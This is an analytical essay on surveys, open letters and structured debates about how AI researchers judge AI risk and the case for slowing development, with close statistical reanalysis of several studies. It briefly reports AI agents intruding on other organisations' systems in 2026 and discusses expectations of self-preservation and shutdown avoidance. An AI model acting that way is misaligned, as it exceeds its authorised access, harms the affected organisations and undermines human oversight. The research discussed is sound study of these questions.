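In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues found that ML researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity's future, but largely agreed that society should give safety research a higher priority. ML researchers who want both safety and speed can ask for more safety funding without asking for slower progress. Many alignment researchers, however, think their field lacks time, among other things.

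ESPAI asked what pace of AI progress would be best, not what policies researchers supported. A researcher could think slower progress would be better for humanity and still oppose any attempt to impose it, because they expect governments to do it badly or other countries to carry on.

In the UCL survey from the summer of 2024, about 40% of the researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% favoured pushing ahead, according to Tech Brew. The rest presumably took neither side.

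Rejecting maximum speed is a modest position that people can hold even if they are happy with the current pace or only want companies to spend a few more weeks on testing. Anyone who wanted a pause or a dramatic slowdown should also have rejected maximum speed, so support for AE Studio's much stronger statement would probably have been well below 40% among UCL's respondents. That would be at least 20 points lower than among the alignment researchers surveyed a few months earlier. The gap would be at least 15 points when counting only published alignment researchers, which is a fairer comparison because UCL's respondents had all written papers.

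These are minimum gaps, and the true gaps may be much larger. They also depend on who replied. Few of the people UCL invited finished its survey, and AE Studio recruited on forums where worry about AI is common.

### Did a majority want a slowdown by November 2026?

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published by Digital Journal on 7 November, reported on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The article presented the result as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

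That would be an important change if the survey reached ordinary ML researchers. But the original report is hard to trace, and it is unclear who ran the survey, how they chose the researchers, what share replied or how they worded the question. A bare majority would be unsurprising if they recruited through safety organisations, since AE Studio found more than 60% support in such a group in 2024. The same result would suggest a large shift in opinion if they wrote to thousands of conference authors and a good share replied.

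Sample size matters too. Severin Field's newsletter, The Attack Surface, describes interviews with 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Such interviews are useful for learning how people reason, but in a sample of 25, "more than half" could mean 13 people, and the margin of error would be around 20 percentage points either way.

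Poll results can vary widely even within one population. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, each worded differently. The share of Americans who said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Differences in dates and samples may explain some of that 22-point spread, but it is larger than the gap between UCL's 40% and a bare majority.

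The phrase "frontier AI development" could also have raised support. The ESPAI and UCL questions were about AI in general, which includes the respondents' own work. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a researcher who uses machine learning to read medical scans could support stopping those companies without expecting to lose anything. The phrase "slowing or stopping" combines a moderate policy with a drastic one, as AE Studio's statement does.

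A real shift in opinion is still plausible. AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems during 2026, as Hendrix describes, and industry leaders including Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a more moderate pace. Researchers who answered ESPAI in October 2023 had seen nothing like this. Putting the ESPAI question, word for word, to a new sample from the same conferences would show whether researchers' views have changed.

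### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a letter from people who build the most advanced AI systems, a group that LEAP's organisers had found hard to recruit. It warns that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. According to Fortune (2026), one of the researchers' central concerns was how this process, known as recursive self-improvement, would interact with misalignment. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, there may be little time to notice that its goals have gone wrong.

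The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people control how fast automated AI development goes. They argued that the world might need more time and that no company or country could easily secure it alone, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

Suppose each of two AI companies would most like to race ahead while its rival slows down. Its second choice is for both to slow down, its third is for both to race, and its last is to slow down alone. Each company then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred to slow down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An employee of either company could oppose their company slowing down alone but support a treaty that made everyone slow down. Survey questions that don't mention coordination cannot detect this combination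 of views.

The signatories' comments differed in how far they went. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for it voluntarily before the government got involved. Laura Weidinger objected to a "mindless race" without assurances on governance and safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes a blunter signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Another OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

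Gao would presumably have agreed with AE Studio's statement. Schulman didn't say in his comment whether the slowdown should happen now. Counting everyone who signed as wanting AI slowed would therefore exaggerate support, although some people who want a complete stop may have refused to sign because they considered the letter's demands too weak.

By 28 July, 1,134 AI staff had signed the letter asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026). The letter's website later listed 1,171 signatories, and Field's newsletter gave 1,224. The rise shows that more people heard about the letter or decided to sign it, but a petition doesn't record how many others read it and disagreed.

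Estimating what share of eligible employees agreed with the letter would require knowing how many saw it and why some of them didn't sign. If 10,000 saw it, the 1,171 signatories were about 12% of them, but if 100,000 did, they were about 1%. Even an exact percentage would be hard to interpret, because non-signatories include opponents, people who agree but never sign petitions, and people who worry about their jobs. Some employees may also have felt pressure to sign because their leaders had. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

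The letter does show that concern about the pace of AI reaches the top of the companies developing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and long a leading advocate of rapid development, was shaken when an OpenAI agent breached the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and later said that AI development might have to be paced so that society could adapt. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead.

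### Effective altruists

The surveys described earlier measured how much priority EAs give to AI risk. That is a poor guide to whether they want a pause, because people who agree that AI is extremely dangerous can disagree about whether a pause would reduce the danger.

In 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the participants as longtermists, forecasters and existential risk campaigners who all thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. They still disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse. For instance, a pause that binds only the most careful companies could let less careful ones take the lead.

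The participants came closer to agreeing on what a successful pause would require. Governments would ban frontier models, which they might define as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would either remain legal or need approval from a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. That limit on computing power would have held AI roughly where it was in 2023. Companies have since trained many models that exceed it, so imposing it now would mean going backwards, and someone who supported it then might not support it today.

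Debate organisers want speakers who disagree, so the range of views on the panel cannot show how many EAs hold each one. AE Studio's liberty scores cannot replace asking EAs directly whether they support a pause. EAs scored lower on liberty than alignment researchers did, which might make them more willing to accept a government-enforced pause, but only if valuing liberty makes people oppose one.

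## Which safety-field beliefs do other ML researchers reject, and why?

Other ML researchers are divided over much of what safety researchers believe, but they firmly reject little of it. When Severin Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), safety researchers strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Academics' average answers on both points were close to neutral. Academics and engineers leaned most clearly against the safety researchers' view that existing methods can produce AGI. Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature, but people who are already worried are also more likely to join the safety field. When 22 sceptics and worried experts spent two months working through each other's arguments, most could explain the other side's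 case, but hardly anyone was persuaded by it.

### What the groups disagree about

Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. The rest were about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the questionnaire, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

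| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Share of all respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Existing ML methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
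| Some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 57% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 17% |

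All three groups averaged a little above neutral on self-preservation, so academics seem to accept this premise of the safety field about as readily as safety researchers do. They are much less sure that a self-preservation drive would stop anyone from turning the AI off.

All three groups also thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though safety researchers agreed more strongly. Since 77% of respondents agreed with that statement and 43% called the risks overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because someone can find talk of extinction exaggerated and still want engineers to take a smaller risk seriously.

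Safety researchers agreed more strongly than other researchers that some AIs may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Their average was a full point above that of academics and slightly further above that of people in industry. These averages don't support Field's description of the view as one shared across the usual divides.

The doubts about existing methods are consistent with the AAAI survey of March 2025, in which most researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Field's respondents apparently answered in 2024, and AI has since had successes in mathematics, so fewer of them might now doubt that existing methods can outdo the best scientists, at least in mathematics.

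### A safety group of seven

The safety group was tiny. All nine of its averages are multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7, 1.29 is 9/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), as they would be if seven people had chosen whole numbers. The academics' averages fit a group of 55, and the industry averages fit a group of 14. In a group of seven, one person moving from "disagree" to "agree" shifts the average by 0.29.

The gap between the seven safety researchers and 55 academics on the statement that risks are overstated is 1.70 points, with a rough margin of error of 0.94, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.6 points. The margin is 1.96 × 1.19 × √(1/7 + 1/55), where 1.19 is the standard deviation Field gives for the answers and 7 and 55 are the group sizes.

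| Statement | Gap between safety researchers and academics | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are overstated | 1.70 | 0.94 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.32 | 1.03 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| AIs may be moral patients | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Researchers should be concerned | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| AIs will be tools without goals | 0.52 | 0.84 |
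| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Safety work wastes time | 0.15 | 0.93 |

Five gaps are larger than their margins of error, though the gap on moral patients barely is. After correction for nine comparisons, only the gaps on overstated risks and on turning AIs off remain statistically significant.

The same calculation shows that the near-agreements are weak evidence of real agreement. Safety researchers' and academics' averages on self-preservation differ by 0.36 points, but the margin of error is 0.81, so the true gap could be more than a full point.

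The margins may be slightly too wide, because they use the spread of answers across all respondents, and the safety researchers probably agreed with one another more than respondents as a whole did. Their seven answers about turning AIs off can average 9/7 only if they were five 1s and two 2s, or six 1s and a 3, so nobody in the group thought an off switch would always work.

A bigger problem is that the formula treats the seven as a random draw from all safety researchers. Most came from one fellowship, which Field also took part in, and people who train together may share more views than the wider field does. The survey is good evidence that some safety researchers differ sharply from most academics on two points. AE Studio's survey of 125 respondents is a better source for the average view in the safety field, though its questions covered different things.

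### "Controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent"

Field also found two sets of beliefs that tend to go together. People with the "AI as a controllable tool" view tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People with the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view tend to expect future AIs to have drives for self-preservation and want researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. They think of future AIs as more like a new species than software.

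Respondents' ratings of the statement that we can always turn AIs off varied with when they wanted AGI to be built. The average rating was 3.4 among those who wanted it "soon" and 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

The labels are a useful summary, but correlations between beliefs don't show that there are two kinds of researcher. Height and weight are correlated too, and people don't fall into two distinct sizes. Field linked any two beliefs with a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25, which is a low threshold. Some of the links are also nearly automatic. For example, anyone who thinks the risks are overstated is less likely to think that researchers should be concerned about them.

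The clusters don't correspond closely to professions either. Safety researchers and academics differ by no more than the margin of error on the statements about goals and self-preservation, the two that best capture the difference between a tool and an agent.

### Do sceptics know less about AI safety?

Field's explanation for much of the scepticism is unfamiliarity. Respondents said how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. These are the shares who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it:

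| Idea | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to adopt the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
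| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |

Of the respondents, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it. The paper's abstract slightly overstates their ignorance by claiming that only 21% had heard of it. Respondents could also hold the belief without knowing the term. About half expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so at least 14% of all respondents expected this while knowing next to nothing about "instrumental convergence".

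People who knew these ideas were less sceptical. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the familiar group included safety researchers, who know the literature through their work. If everyone answered both questions, about 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and four of them thought AIs can always be turned off. None of the seven safety researchers thought so, and excluding them leaves four out of 19, or 21%. A gap as large as the one between 21% and 41% would occur by chance about one time in ten.

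The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23. As with the similar pattern in ESPAI, we can't tell from it whether the knowledge or the worry came first. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use this to argue that alarm comes from not understanding how AI works, and that argument would be as strong as the one that scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature.

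Field included an experiment, which is a better test. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three warned about dangerous technology: the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, the engineer Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which forecasts very rapid AI progress. The fourth, a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

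Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to rule out chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Some understood the argument they read but disliked it. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that extending trends as naively as the reading did would eventually imply transistors smaller than physics allows.

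This is weak evidence against the knowledge explanation, because the test was so small. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individuals' ratings typically changed by about 0.8 points, the test could reliably detect a difference only if a text moved opinion by nearly half a point more than the WIRED article did. The reading also took less than five minutes, much less time than a person who knows the safety literature has spent on it.

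### Longer conversations with ML researchers

*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes interviews that Vael Gates held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented some reasons for concern about advanced AI and discussed the researcher's reactions. Field later used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts and turned them into the statements in the 2025 survey.

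Gates asked interviewees about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five accepted it at some point in the conversation and 40 never did. Common objections were that researchers would solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI, that testing would catch faults before release, and that designers would not choose such a dangerous objective. Some said that alignment need not be perfect, or that people are badly aligned with one another too.

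In most of these objections, interviewees accepted that AI could go wrong but were confident that people would fix it. Other objections were about priorities. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI than about misaligned AGI, and 11 said that humanity faces worse dangers.

Having heard of AI alignment beforehand made little difference to whether interviewees accepted the argument. Of the roughly 40 interviewees (41%) who had heard of it, about 25 (63%) accepted the argument, compared with 30 of the other 57 (53%). With so few people, a gap of ten points could easily be chance.

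These results still support part of Field's explanation. If half of the researchers who have never heard of alignment find the central argument valid once someone explains it, some of them may be unconcerned only because nobody has explained it to them. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

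It is easier to agree with an interviewer for an hour than to agree on an anonymous form. People can also accept that an argument is valid without thinking catastrophe likely, and a "lasting effect" need not mean more concern. One person, who was not the interviewer, sorted most of the answers into categories, and Gates did not check all of that work.

### Who joins the field, and who answers surveys

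Safety researchers would be more worried than other machine learning researchers even if learning about AI risk never changed anyone's mind, because worried people have more reason to go into safety. Suppose 1,000 people finish a degree in machine learning. A hundred of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, and the other 900 put it at 3%. If a fifth of the worried group and 1% of the others go into safety, the field gains 20 worried people and nine of the others, with an average estimate of 21.6%. The 971 who go elsewhere average 5.2%, about a quarter as high.

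The figures are invented, but self-selection can produce very large differences in practice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports the audience's answers to a version of ESPAI's extinction question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the ML researchers. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and was asked more than two years later, after a great deal of progress in AI, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

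Selection also affects the samples of other ML researchers, because sceptics may not answer surveys about AI risk. Field's consent form told people that the questions would cover AI safety concepts. Gates left AI safety out of the invitations and asked instead about the benefits and risks of AI and how the researcher would like colleagues to see it. The response rate was still very low, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people.

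If the most dismissive academics didn't answer Field's survey, the real gap between academics and safety researchers is wider than the one Field found. Recruiting the safety researchers from a fellowship could have made the measured gap too wide or too narrow.

Selection into the safety field does not show who is right. People may join because they have noticed a danger that their colleagues have missed, or because they are easily alarmed. Selection also cannot explain why a hundred of the thousand graduates were worried to begin with.

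### Long debates that changed few minds

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave superforecasters and experts about four months to inform and persuade each other, but few changed their minds. This suggests that sceptics don't disagree only because they lack information. However, former participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results partly blamed the format. They had debated in written comments within teams of a dozen or so mostly anonymous people. One often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the subject by then. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

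The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much more contact between participants. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025. The 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two subject experts, came from the earlier tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism.

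The sceptics and the concerned participants argued for eight weeks on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, most of them with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. AI taking control while most people survived would not have counted.

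| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three cited how governments and the public reacted to AI after GPT-4 was released. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's case mostly matched what the other group had written. But as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out, the sceptics' account of the concerned side left out the first argument on that group's own list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

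This is the strongest evidence that ignorance is not the main cause of the disagreement, but the participants were chosen because they firmly disagreed, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, not ML researchers. An ML researcher who has never thought about extinction might be easier to persuade than someone who has already rejected the argument in a tournament.

### What would change their minds?

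Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. For each one they gave the chance that the event would happen and their estimate of existential risk if it did. The organisers calculated what the estimate must be if it didn't.

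| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Risk if yes / if no: concerned | Risk if yes / if no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
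| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people. Answering the question about evaluators would narrow the gap between the two sides more than answering any of the other questions, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that it would close only about 5% of the gap.

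For example, in the pair of participants ranked in the middle for that question, the concerned one put the risk at 22.9% and the sceptic at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If evaluators didn't find them, the gap would shrink to about 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasters' views into a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than before.

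Most of the expected agreement comes from the concerned side becoming a little less worried if AI still can't do these things in 2030.

The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 make a positive answer more likely but don't settle the question, because a positive answer requires evaluators to conclude that leading models can do all three things outside the laboratory. Some concerned participants would find a positive answer reassuring, because it would mean evaluators had caught the problem in time.

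The 5% does not prove that events before 2030 hardly matter. Someone who expects evidence to raise their estimate should already have raised it, so expected changes of mind are always modest. For example, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance that it will later exceed 1%. Yet the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators found the dangerous abilities. The 5% also applies to one question at a time, and nobody asked participants how they would react to several surprises together.

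AI has since solved so many open problems that the mathematics question already looks answered. According to the participants' own figures, this should have made almost no difference to either side.

The two sides also trusted different people. News that leading alignment researchers had become much less worried would cut the median concerned participant's estimate to 6%, but would not change the median sceptic's. Sceptics would respond most to superforecasters changing their minds. Participants on both sides probably reasoned that if people they trusted had changed their minds, there must be good evidence. But because the two sides trust different people, an argument can convince everyone in one camp and have no effect on the other.

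These conditional forecasts are shaky. The organisers asked twice what would follow if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk in that case was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour. The same disasters went from raising the group's estimate to lowering it.

### Two ways of reasoning about the future

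The sides disagreed much less about whether AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being. The median probability of such an outcome over the next thousand years was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The concerned group put nearly all of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries, so part of the dispute is about how soon these outcomes might happen. But the groups also disagreed widely about disasters this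 century that some people would survive. The concerned group's median probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period this century was 32%, compared with 1% for the sceptics.

Sceptics thought that AI would lack physical abilities for a long time, that killing everyone would be very hard, and that people would respond to warning signs. They saw no particular reason for AI to develop goals that required human extinction. Concerned participants thought that almost any ambitious goal would give an AI a reason to take resources from people, and doubted that companies racing each other would be careful enough.

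These points rested on a disagreement about which outcome needs explaining. One concerned participant described the sceptics as assuming success by default and the concerned side as assuming failure. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 40% chance given the ones before. The risk is then 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Now suppose survival requires five things to go right, again each with an 80% chance given the ones before. The chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the risk is about 67%. Both calculations are correct, but the results differ because each treats a different outcome as the default and breaks the other into steps.

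The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

These habits may go beyond AI. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of the risk from nuclear weapons and pathogens, which special knowledge of AI would not explain. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics met deadlines more reliably. Early readers of their report guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience, but nobody had measured either trait.

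Differences in values seem to matter less than differences over causes and forecasts. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, 40% of the root disagreements about existential risk concerned cause and effect, 26% concerned forecasts, and 11% concerned values.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether the concerned side's reliance on long theoretical arguments should count against it. One thought such arguments were unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them, and that failing to persuade proven forecasters is a bad sign. The reply has some force, but superforecasters earned their record on questions that resolved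 within about two years, mostly in geopolitics, and they underestimated the pace of AI progress by more than the experts did.

ML researchers may have different reasons from these sceptics. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed shared the sceptics' confidence that people would notice problems and fix them. But 22% of all those interviewed thought humanity would never build AGI, and most of the academics in Field's study doubted that existing methods could produce it. Researchers with those doubts can dismiss the danger without deciding whether a powerful AI would be safe, but they may find it harder to do so as AI improves.
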